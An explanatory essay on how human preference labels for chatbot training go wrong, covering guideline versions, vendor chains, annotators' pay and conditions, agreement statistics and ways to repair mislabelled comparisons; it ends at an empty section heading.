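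Without version numbers, a change of rule can look like disagreement between people. For example, two answers about a dead parent's debts might differ only in that one includes a suitable referral to a lawyer. Under version 1.0, the answer without the referral wins by rule 6. Under version 2.0, the answer with it wins by rule 4. If a third of the labels on such items come from the first ten days, under version 1.0, and the rest from later, under version 2.0, and every annotator follows the current version perfectly, then two labels from the same version will always agree. But two labels chosen at random from the whole set will agree only 56% of the time ((1/3)² + (2/3)²), close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

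A lead who sees only the 56% might decide the question is a matter of taste, or retrain careful annotators. An annotator who did most of their work in the first ten days would seem especially unreliable, because most of the other labels follow the new rule. Majority voting wouldn't help, since the result would depend on how many labels each item received before day 11.

Annotators should also get all their answers through one written channel. If the lead answers one person by email and another in a call, the two may follow different rules under the same version of the guidelines. Tseng and colleagues recommend sending written answers to everyone at the same time, for example within 24 hours, and a written summary after any meeting. The exception is when several people are labelling the same item so that the lead can measure agreement. An answer about that item would spoil the measurement,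 so the lead should wait until all of them have finished.

The lead still has to choose when a change to the guidelines takes effect. If it starts with the next weekly batch, each batch follows a single version, but annotators might keep applying the old rule for several days. The lead can avoid this by immediately telling annotators to skip the affected items, and paying them for those items, until the new version is ready. If a change affects one comparison in ten, the project postpones 240 comparisons a day and adds no more wrong labels.

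## Instructions passed through data vendors

In the invented finance project, the lead can write to all 40 annotators directly. Large AI developers usually reach annotators through a data vendor. A rule goes from the developer's researchers to a manager at the vendor, then to a project lead, then to the reviewers who check finished work, and then to the annotators. The annotators' questions have to go back through the same people.

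Some chains are longer because the vendor gets workers through other companies. According to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, the vendor GlobalLogic directly employs some of the people who work on Google's products and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. A vendor can also go out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a letter in which the vendor Sama told its creditors that it was winding down. If a vendor closed mid-project, the developer would lose the leads and reviewers who knew how annotators had been interpreting the rules.

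### What each step can lose

Suppose the developer dislikes needless referrals because the finance chatbot will go into a bank's app, where every user can already message an adviser. The vendor's manager deletes this explanation because it could identify the client, so annotators see only rule 6, which is to mark such referrals down. Without knowing the reason for the rule, they can't tell whether an answer that ends with "ask your adviser in the app" makes a needless referral or does exactly what the developer wants.

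Suppose an annotator asks a reviewer a question on Monday. The reviewer tells the project lead on Tuesday, the lead raises it in Friday's call with the developer, and the reply reaches the annotators on Wednesday of the following week. Everyone has acted fairly promptly, but if one comparison in ten depends on the answer, the 40 annotators have made 1,680 such comparisons without it in those seven working days.

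Reviewers can also change a rule without meaning to. Suppose four reviewers each check ten annotators, and one reviewer believes that answers should always refer customers to an adviser. Annotators learn to follow their own reviewer and do so 90% of the time. In otherwise equal pairs, annotators overall then choose the answer with the referral 30% of the time instead of 10%, and its disadvantage in the reward model shrinks from 2.20 points to 0.85. The ten annotators behind this change have excellent scores because the reviewer who misled them also grades them.

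Clients don't have to be anonymous. In Project Lily, the OpenAI project whose guides 404 Media obtained, contractors know they are rating ChatGPT. Cox reports that contractors also learn from the guides what OpenAI wants to change, such as flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. To protect users, OpenAI doesn't show contractors usernames, and it says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before they read a conversation. The company acknowledges that the filter can remove too little or too much. If it removed the user's country, an annotator might again prefer a telephone number that the user can't call.

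### What data workers report

Confidentiality agreements stop many annotators from describing their work, so it is hard to know how often instructions get lost. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which campaigns for better conditions in these jobs, produced the report with TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America. The researchers found participants through social media and workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to hear about the survey and answer it, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole workforce.

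14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to achieve to remain in good standing. Half found this somewhat unclear, and 36% found it very unclear. The question was about how employers judge workers, not about the annotation guidelines, so respondents who found their employer's standards unclear may still have known exactly how to label an item.

The answers about training are more relevant to the data. Of the respondents, 15% rated their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective, and 36% not effective. In the detailed results, nearly half (46%) said they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a week or more, and 37% said this happened at least once a month. The report's summary gives 87% as the share who regularly get such tasks, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

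In the interviews, a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said they had to reach 97% accuracy with documents that didn't cover the range of answers to be rated. A fact checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. A former worker at Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, recalled that a reviewer who didn't know the subject had marked them down. Managers preferred to have people raise their average by doing more tasks rather than spend time on an appeal. The report includes no replies from the vendors to these accounts.

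AWU-CWA and TechEquity also cite TechCrunch's reporting on a change to Google's rules in late 2024. Google had encouraged raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but then told them to rate the parts they understood. Under the new rule, an annotator who could judge the style of an answer about drug doses, but not the doses themselves, would rate the style.

### Expert projects that stop without notice

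Experts can earn far more than the survey's median of $15 an hour, and Bianet mentions rates of $150 and above. But their projects often start, change and stop at short notice. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, reports that Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined, then cancelled it. A later project was nearly identical, except that she also had to write questions the model would answer wrongly. She had the same time for each task but earned $8 an hour less.

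A designer whom Dzieza calls Lindsay was one of about 5,000 people labelling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project early because of "scope changes" and invited the workers to do the same job for $16 an hour. Lindsay recalls that the new project had no team leads and no channels for help and support. Workers filled the remaining channels with questions, including whether they had to repeat their assessments. In a first-person account on Longreads (2026), another worker recalls that the software, the Slack channel and the project's documents disappeared overnight, without a message.

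These are mostly recollections. Dzieza also quotes some written material, including a supervisor's message acknowledging that $16 was below the minimum wage in some states, but that message documents the pay rather than the confusion. Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. That reasonably explains the pauses, but not why a project with thousands of people would have nobody to answer questions.

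The developers cause some of the disruption. They buy a batch of data, train a model on it, and may then want something different or nothing more. A senior employee of a data company told Dzieza that AI developers tell vendors little, so vendors inevitably tell workers little. The disruption harms the data because annotators who leave take what they have learned with them. When a project resumes with new people, they have the written rules but none of the answers that their predecessors got in Slack.

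### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI's projects for using AI in their work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The internal document for reviewers repeats the ban but doesn't allow them to use detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and they must consider these signs together rather than rely on any one.

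The document states the rule but not how many people broke it. One contractor said people lose their jobs over it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of their work.

Reviewers also may not tell annotators why they suspect them, since people who know the signs of AI use can hide them. This is sensible, but it leaves an innocent person with nothing specific to correct or dispute. Suppose that 5% of contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the others. Reviewers would then rightly suspect 4% of all contractors and wrongly suspect 4.75%, so more than half of the suspects would be innocent. How many innocent people lose their jobs depends on how the vendor checks suspicions, which Mercor's statement doesn't explain. People who write fast or like dashes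 are at greater risk, and if they leave, the data lose some human variety.

There are good reasons for the ban. Cox mentions model collapse, in which models get worse when developers train them on text that models wrote. Developers do use such text deliberately, but then they know where it came from. When annotators break the ban, the developer has paid for independent human judgement and wrongly thinks it has received it.

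Suppose eight of the 40 finance annotators secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better, and it picks the one with "consult an adviser" 90% of the time. The other 32 are indifferent to the phrase. Across the dataset, annotators then choose the answer with the phrase 58% of the time. By the idealised calculation used earlier, with beta at 0.1, training on this data would raise the share of the model's answers containing the phrase from 10% to about 74%. The eight would also look like the project's most reliable annotators, because they would agree with one another more than the others do. If they used the chatbot to write answers, they would copy its structure and habitual wording into the instruction data.

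Other contractors get nearly the opposite instruction. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for GlobalLogic. He recalled that workers who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of doing their own research. Someone who moves from one vendor to another could easily misjudge what is allowed, even though asking a chatbot for a fact is different from having it write the label.

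### Why a safe guess pays better than a question

Deadlines can push annotators to use AI even when they know the rule against it. A retail expert told Dzieza that her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help. Most annotators under pressure probably just guess what the reviewer will accept.

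Pay per task makes it reasonable for annotators not to ask questions. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 cents per task. At those rates, a worker who stops to write a question loses the pay for several tasks.

Suppose the finance project pays $1.50 for each comparison the reviewer accepts, and a comparison takes six minutes. An annotator isn't sure how to apply a rule and has an 80% chance of guessing right. Writing a question would take another six minutes, time that could have earned them $1.50. Knowing the answer is worth 30 cents on each item the rule affects, so the question pays for itself after five such items. If the annotator sees six of them a day, asking is worth it as long as the reply comes at once and the project continues. If the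 reply takes seven working days, the annotator may reasonably doubt that the project will last that long. Waiting for a colleague to ask is cheaper still, but all 40 annotators can reason the same way, so the question may never be asked.

Time limits have the same effect. Of the people surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% had an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers recalled getting five minutes' pay for checking a video that could last three hours, or losing an hour's pay when a task expired. Fear of removal adds to the pressure, since 31% had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. One of Dzieza's interviewees could be dismissed for a wrong judgment, but when he asked his managers for guidance, they sent a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment".

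When annotators have to guess, the safest choice is whatever a hurried reviewer is least likely to reject, such as the longer answer or the one with a warning, so many of them can err in the same direction. But more than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skip or escalate tasks because they have too little time, which developers should prefer to guessing. Nobody seems to have measured how many labels in a real project are guesses of this kind.

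Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage in each country where it operates, makes its rates clear and lets workers stop a task with sensitive content at any time. The same story reports that its subsidiary Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. The two claims can't both be true of the same tasks, and the story doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Monitoring and bonuses

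Vendors could try to pay for quality instead of quantity, but they would have to measure quality first. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to do this, using a model in which an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. An expert can label some of the same items and count how often the two agree, or the annotator can be given some items twice without being told.

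Comparing annotators with experts is a weak check of care when the answers are close. Suppose 70% of people, and 70% of experts, prefer answer A. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take roughly 10,000 items. About 100 items are enough if annotators see the same items twice and careful people repeat their own choice 95% of the time, because the less careful annotator would do so only 86% of the time.

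Real datasets also contain easier comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would need to check 100 to 500 items per annotator. An annotator might label 1,000 items a week, so the developer could almost as well hire the experts to do the labelling. Far fewer checks were enough for the fourth dataset, where one answer was usually clearly better.

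They then compare an all-or-nothing bonus, paid to annotators who pass a threshold, with one that rises in proportion to measured quality. Both leave the developer worse off than an ideal contract based on perfect knowledge of each annotator's effort. With n checked items, that loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the proportional bonus and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), under the threshold bonus. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the first loss to about a hundredth and the second to about a fourteenth. A proportional bonus also seems kinder to an annotator who would narrowly miss a threshold through bad luck.

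The method's weakness is its assumption that careless labels are random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is careless but consistent, and so is one who always reads "responsible" as "cautious". Both would get the full bonus for repeated items. Paying for consistency could encourage such habits, because a simple shortcut is easier to repeat than a careful judgement. The method is useful for finding people who click at random, but the developer needs another way to find a misreading that annotators share.

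### The state annotators are in

Working conditions might also affect the labels more directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in annotators' attention, mood or self-control under such conditions. The shift becomes a problem for the data when it changes which answers annotators choose. For example, annotators who spend weeks reading about violence might start to prefer replies that immediately offer strong emotional reassurance over calmer ones that get to practical help sooner.

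They suggest two ways this could happen. The comparisons may contain distressing content, or people may carry over strain from other work, such as labelling harmful material for the same vendor. Unlike sycophancy, the effect wouldn't depend on whether an answer agrees with the user.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis yet. The 2026 paper makes five predictions and proposes a pilot study to look for the expected style in publicly available models. Testing some of these predictions would require data that only developers and vendors hold. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Even if the pilot found the style, the cause could be the guidelines, the users' tastes or another part of the training.

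A vendor could run a more direct test by giving annotators a few standard pairs at random times, some after a break and some after several hours of distressing tasks, and comparing their choices. Preference datasets usually lack the necessary records (time on task, breaks and earlier content), though a vendor that tracks its workers to the second probably has some of them.

### Keeping a direct channel open

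Developers have several reasons to avoid direct contact with annotators. Competitors could learn where a model is weak from a list of what its annotators are working on. A developer that needs chemists for three weeks and biologists after that doesn't want to employ either. Some projects are also too large for personal contact. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. If each of them asked one question a week and each answer took three minutes, the developer would spend 500 hours a week answering. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that secrecy also keeps annotators from asking for more money, because they can't prove what they have done.

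A vendor can usually keep the client's name secret and still tell annotators the purpose of the work. Telling them that "the users can already message an adviser" would have settled the question about rule 6 without identifying the bank. Many annotators on a large project ask the same question, so one employee of the developer could reply to everyone in a shared channel, under a job title instead of a name. The vendor would still recruit, schedule and pay the annotators.

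Reviewers need the same contact with the developer. In the finance project, all four reviewers could label the same 20 pairs each week and discuss their differences with the developer's lead. This would reveal that one of them favors referrals before ten annotators had picked up the same habit. The developer could also ask a few randomly chosen annotators each week to explain a label, which would provide some of the direct contact that OpenAI's researchers had with about 80 people in 2020.

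None of this will work if annotators lose pay by asking questions. The contract should require the vendor to pay them by the hour or give them paid time for questions, leave skipped and escalated items out of their scores, and let someone other than their reviewer decide an appeal. These terms make each label more expensive, and a vendor that competes on price won't offer them unless the developer asks.

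No controlled trial seems to have compared such arrangements. IBM's comparison of its employees with an outside group comes closest, but the two groups also differed in pay and experience. A developer can still run a small test of its own chain by slipping an item that the rules don't cover into the normal work, then counting how many annotators ask about it and how many days they wait for an answer.

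## Finding a shared misreading in the data

The lead of the invented finance project now has thousands of labels and wants to know whether the annotators understood the rules. The usual approach is to measure how often annotators agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the managers among them aimed for high agreement because they felt others wouldn't accept their data without it, though they acknowledged that annotators can agree on a wrong label.

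### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators each check the same 1,000 chatbot answers for serious errors. Each flags 100 answers, and they make the same decision on 860. Their agreement rate is 86%, but serious errors are rare, so two people who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree on about 82%. They would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with this chance agreement, p_e:

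kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

The counts explain the low score. Both annotators flagged the same 30 answers, but each also flagged 70 that the other passed.

*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find triggers of bias in news, had two annotators look for appeals to popularity in 50 articles. One marked three articles and the other four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, so only one article can have been marked by both. Kappa was only 0.23, but it would have been 0.54 if they had marked two of the same articles. When a label is this rare, the lead should look at the counts before drawing conclusions from kappa. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, defines chance agreement differently and gives 0.83 for the 1,000 answers above.

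Cohen's kappa also needs two people who have labelled the same items, whereas 40 annotators usually each label a different selection. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends matching the statistic to the task. Krippendorff's alpha suits this case because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

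alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

For the two annotators above, D_o is 14% and D_e is 18%, so alpha is also about 0.22. On a rating scale, alpha can weight a three-point difference more heavily than a one-point difference.

### Comparing annotators with the lead

Suppose two annotators label a sample in which 40% of the pairs depend on the rule about referrals. Both read that rule backwards, and each also slips on 1% of pairs. If answers A and B win equally often, the annotators agree with each other on 98% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.96, but each agrees with the lead on only 60%, for a kappa of 0.20.

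In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio describe agreement as a prerequisite for valid labels. Agreement suggests that annotators understand the guidelines the same way, but that understanding may be wrong. The lead therefore also has to label a sample before seeing anyone else's choices and compare those labels with the annotators' majority labels.

| | The majority usually matches the lead | The majority often differs from the lead |
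|---|---|---|
| Annotators mostly agree | The rule probably works | A shared misreading, or a mistake by the lead |
| Annotators often disagree | A careless person, if one or two people cause most of the disagreement; hard items, if everyone slips now and then | An unclear rule that people read in different ways; hard items, if the lead's own label changes on a second look |

The table can help a team decide where to look first. For example, if only a third of the annotators misread a rule, the majority label still matches the lead's, so the team needs to check whether the same people disagree each time and in the same direction.

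An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may be using a different definition rather than being careless. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed exactly on 62% of items. In the next round, with one newcomer and two returning annotators, this fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items and the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. If the newcomer had applied the stigma label at random to 66.7% of items, they would have matched each colleague on 42 or 43% of items. The published statistics imply that they matched on about 54 and 55%, so the newcomer probably had a broader idea of stigma. We can't tell from agreement whose idea was closer to what the researchers meant.

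Annotators can lose pay when managers misread the cause of low agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement and rejected the work of large numbers of them. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are ambiguous or that the items lack necessary information, as when a mortgage question doesn't name the country. Letting annotators mark such items "can't be decided" would separate them from questions that the rules fail to cover.

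The lead can be wrong too, so a second expert is useful. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), an expert reviewed labels on which two annotators had agreed, and confirmed 83.3% of them in one part of the dataset and 100% in another. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreement comes from borderline cases, not systematic errors. But the first part had only 15 samples, so 83.3% means one or two wrong labels, and a sample that small can't rule out a shared error.

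*Play Favorites* (2025) describes a larger check, in which a more experienced team labelled 210 randomly chosen items. The regular annotators matched that team 91% of the time on average. However, both teams had trained on the same guidelines, so a misleading rule could have caused the same errors in both sets of labels.

### Narrowing down the cause

Overall rates can hide a problem with a single rule. Suppose the lead labels 300 pairs and sorts them by the rule that should decide each one. Suppose also that every annotator mislabels 10% of pairs by accident and reads rule 6 backwards, and that half of the annotators also read rule 5 backwards.

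| Rule that should decide | Pairs | Two annotators agree | An annotator matches the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 210 | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 60 | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | 30 | 82% | 10% |
| All pairs | 300 | 75% | 74% |

Annotators agree with each other as often under rule 6 as under the rules that work. The lead has to sort the pairs by deciding which rule applies to each, because annotators who misread rule 6 may have recorded a different rule.

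A team can also sort the same labels by date and guideline version. If many annotators' choices change on the day a new version takes effect, its wording is the likely cause. A sudden change on any other day may come from an answer posted in the chat. A slow change suggests drift, which OpenAI's researchers watched for in 2020 by repeating the same kinds of comparison.

The lead can often identify a misreading from annotators' written reasons. "B is safer because it sends the user to an adviser" is more informative than a hundred choices of B without reasons. The most useful reasons are those for pairs on which the lead disagrees with the majority. People sometimes invent a reason after they have chosen, so it also helps to interview a few annotators. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, recommends interviewing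 10 to 20 annotators for the most important datasets.

They also suggest giving annotators 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Someone who keeps changing their answer is careless or has no settled view, while someone who repeats an unusual answer probably reads the rule differently. Repeats won't expose a misreading that annotators share. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. If someone repeats their own choice 90% of the time, the rate measured from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who guesses but not someone who is slightly careless.

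Few projects measure how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported it.

Repeats can also reveal that annotators' standards have changed. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Their understanding of the task had apparently become more similar. Some of the increase in agreement would have happened anyway, because their first scores for some of these texts were more than 50 points apart, and disagreements that large are partly accidental.

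The lead can test whether the wording causes a misreading by randomly splitting the annotators between two versions of a rule. Twenty people read "Mark down a needless referral", and the other 20 read "Mark down a referral unless the user faces a tax dispute, a lawsuit or bankruptcy". Everyone then labels the same pairs. If annotators' rates of choosing the referral have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a gap of more than 13 points between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

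The two versions must set the same criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as a pair but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a criterion. Even a well-matched pair can't prove that a rule is clear, since people might misread both versions in the same way.

### Whether the items, the people or the task cause disagreement

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had 33 graduate students label them several times under different conditions. Each student rated 80 answers one at a time, from 1 to 5, and on another occasion compared the same answers in 40 pairs. Two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

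Students agreed with each other about as much on ratings as on comparisons, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data. But the items that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two tasks. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance.

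Students also often disagreed with themselves. Their comparisons matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, and about 12% were complete reversals.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the task and the choice of annotators. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each item had only two labels per task. If the same items were hard in both tasks, but two people strongly disagreed about a hard item only half the time, the overlap would be just 0.5. The students also never did the same task twice, so some of their reversals may be ordinary inconsistency unrelated to the format.

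The researchers also used small language models as annotators. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. Some of the close agreement isn't surprising, because some pairs were two versions of the same model. The models are still an example of annotators who share a standard that differs from the intended one.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also attributes much disagreement to people. In its case study, annotators judged whether other annotators' labels were valid and accepted about 90% of them. The disagreements had more to do with lasting differences between individuals, and between particular pairs of people, than with difficult items alone. When two annotators disagree about an item, a lead should therefore ask a third person, or ask the question in another form, before deciding that the item is too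 hard.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Some annotators may have no view at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain them too. In PRISM, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, one participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

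To study the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme varied a lot compared with random selections of their own ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

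A simulation in the paper's appendix supports a smaller figure. It repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons, although only one of them removes inconsistent annotators.

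Removing people at random would probably have flipped some verdicts too. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, and 64% of them come from the middle three of the eleven levels of harm they had generated. When 100 people are evenly split on a prompt, the share of a random half who call it harmful varies by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal.

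Their measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose one annotator gives 20 to a question about storing medicines safely and 90 to a request for a dangerous dose, while another gives 90 to both. If the two use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second annotator looks more consistent, although the first judged more carefully. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove some of the best ones, and training on the remaining labels could make a model too cautious.

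The evidence from reworded prompts is more convincing. When two prompts asked for essentially the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help with unsafe reactor operation. There were only three such pairs of prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other pairs.

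So it's credible that some ratings are nearly arbitrary, and that the choice of annotators changes the verdict on borderline prompts. But this evidence doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on reward models is still an open question. Their practical suggestions don't depend on the 18.6% figure: an "unsure" option that annotators can choose without penalty, and a simple choice between acceptable and unacceptable for routine exchanges such as greetings.

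### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreement remains even when everyone understands the question. Li and colleagues asked people to rate harm by their own values, as descriptive guidelines do. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, partly because most of the variation was between prompts. Developers can't predict what any one person thinks from a demographic form, so they have to ask many people to learn the range of opinion.

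In the finance project, two annotators might disagree about whether a blunt answer to someone in debt is refreshingly clear or unkind. If both know the rules, each repeats their own label when shown the same pair of answers again, and the developer has no policy on the point, their disagreement is informative and the lead should keep both labels. If they disagree over whether a loan takes 20 or 24 months to repay, at least one of them has made a mistake.

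Calling a question subjective can also be an excuse for not fixing a vague rule. Annotators who read "responsible" in two ways would give the same answers when asked again and defend them sincerely, so their dispute would look like a difference in values. Before keeping such a disagreement in the data, the lead should give a random half of the annotators a more precise wording. If the dispute disappears in that half, the vague wording caused it.

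### High agreement and easy items

A lead under pressure to raise agreement can do it by dropping difficult pairs. Suppose 70% of the pairs are easy and annotators agree on 90% of them, but they agree on only 60% of the hard ones. Overall agreement is 81%. If the lead drops two-thirds of the hard pairs, agreement rises to 86%, although the annotators don't understand the rules any better.

Gooding and Mansoor tested how this kind of selection affects a reward model. They chose four sets of 2,000 comparisons from those OpenAI collected for its second summarization project, and trained a reward model on each set. They then measured the correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of other summaries. A correlation of 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

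| Comparisons used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| A range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Chosen at random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on examples with varying levels of annotator agreement did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. It also most accurately predicted annotators' choices on 1,267 new comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model can learn to reject obviously bad summaries from superficial features.

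The model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement was far better on factual consistency than the one trained on a range, so the results don't all favour variety. The researchers chose the 1,267 test comparisons at random, so these contained a similar range of agreement, which may have helped the model trained on a range. These results come from one dataset of summaries and from models from 2023. The clearest result is that the comparisons with the lowest agreement produced the worst model on every measure, so difficult pairs are useful only when mixed with easier ones.

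If the vendor in the finance project discarded every disputed pair, it would lose the one about repaying $3,000 at 18%, where annotators disagree because some skip the calculation. The reward model could learn more from the correct label on that pair than from a pair where one answer is plainly rude. So the lead should work out the right label for disputed pairs before letting the vendor discard them.

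## Repairing the labels, and giving the rules to a model instead

In the invented finance project, annotators labelled 2,400 comparisons under a misread rule during a ten-day delay. After the correction, they labelled another 4,800 that depend on the same rule. The lead can drop the first 2,400, reverse their labels, pay annotators to label them again, or leave the data alone and correct the reward model.

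### Relabelling, dropping and reversing

In the table, ordinary slips make 10% of the later labels wrong. The share of early labels that are wrong depends on how often the misreading changed an annotator's choice, so the table covers two cases.

| Repair | Comparisons left | Score difference learned if 90% of early labels are wrong | Score difference learned if 70% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
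| Relabel | 7,200 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Drop | 4,800 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Reverse | 7,200 | 2.20 | 1.61 |

Relabelling takes all 40 annotators a full day, which comes to about $17,000 at the price in Lambert's example. Finding the affected comparisons may take nearly as long, because they are scattered among 24,000, and sorting those at half a minute each would take 200 hours. Searching by recorded rule number would miss some. The new labels should come from people who can't see the old ones. Even then, the answers they compare come from an older version of the model.

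Dropping the affected comparisons requires the same sorting but no new labels, and 4,800 comparisons are plenty for learning one rule. But dropping doesn't work when the correction comes late. If the lead discovers the misreading on the last day, all 7,200 comparisons are removed, and the reward model learns nothing about the rule.

Reversing the early labels is as good as relabelling if the misreading nearly always changed the choice. If it changed the choice only 70% of the time, reversing also turns 720 correct labels into wrong ones. The lead can first relabel 100 of the early comparisons to see which case applies.

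When nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, removing suspect comparisons seems safer than reversing them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets and trained a small Llama model on each result. Ten of the methods form five pairs that differ only in whether they remove or reverse the suspect comparisons. Removal led to the higher average score in 16 of 20 cases.

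The method with the best scores overall removed comparisons where a majority of six public reward models disagreed with the label. The researchers read 50 comparisons that this method had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt. Some of the labels were right.

Misreading a rule produces errors that are all in the same direction, so reversing the labels suits these errors better than it suited those comparisons. But automatic cleaning could miss the misreading entirely. If the six reward models had learned from annotators who favored referrals, their votes would keep the wrong labels. Another reward model gave the experiment's final scores, so the evaluation wasn't neutral either.

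Sometimes a rule determines the correct label without anyone rereading the item. When Mu and colleagues repaired their safety data, they took the refusals they needed from a list of about 50. They could rank these low because any refusal of a harmless request is wrong, however it's worded. Rule 6 of the finance project can't be applied this way, because somebody has to judge whether two answers are "otherwise equal".

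### Controlling for the phrase

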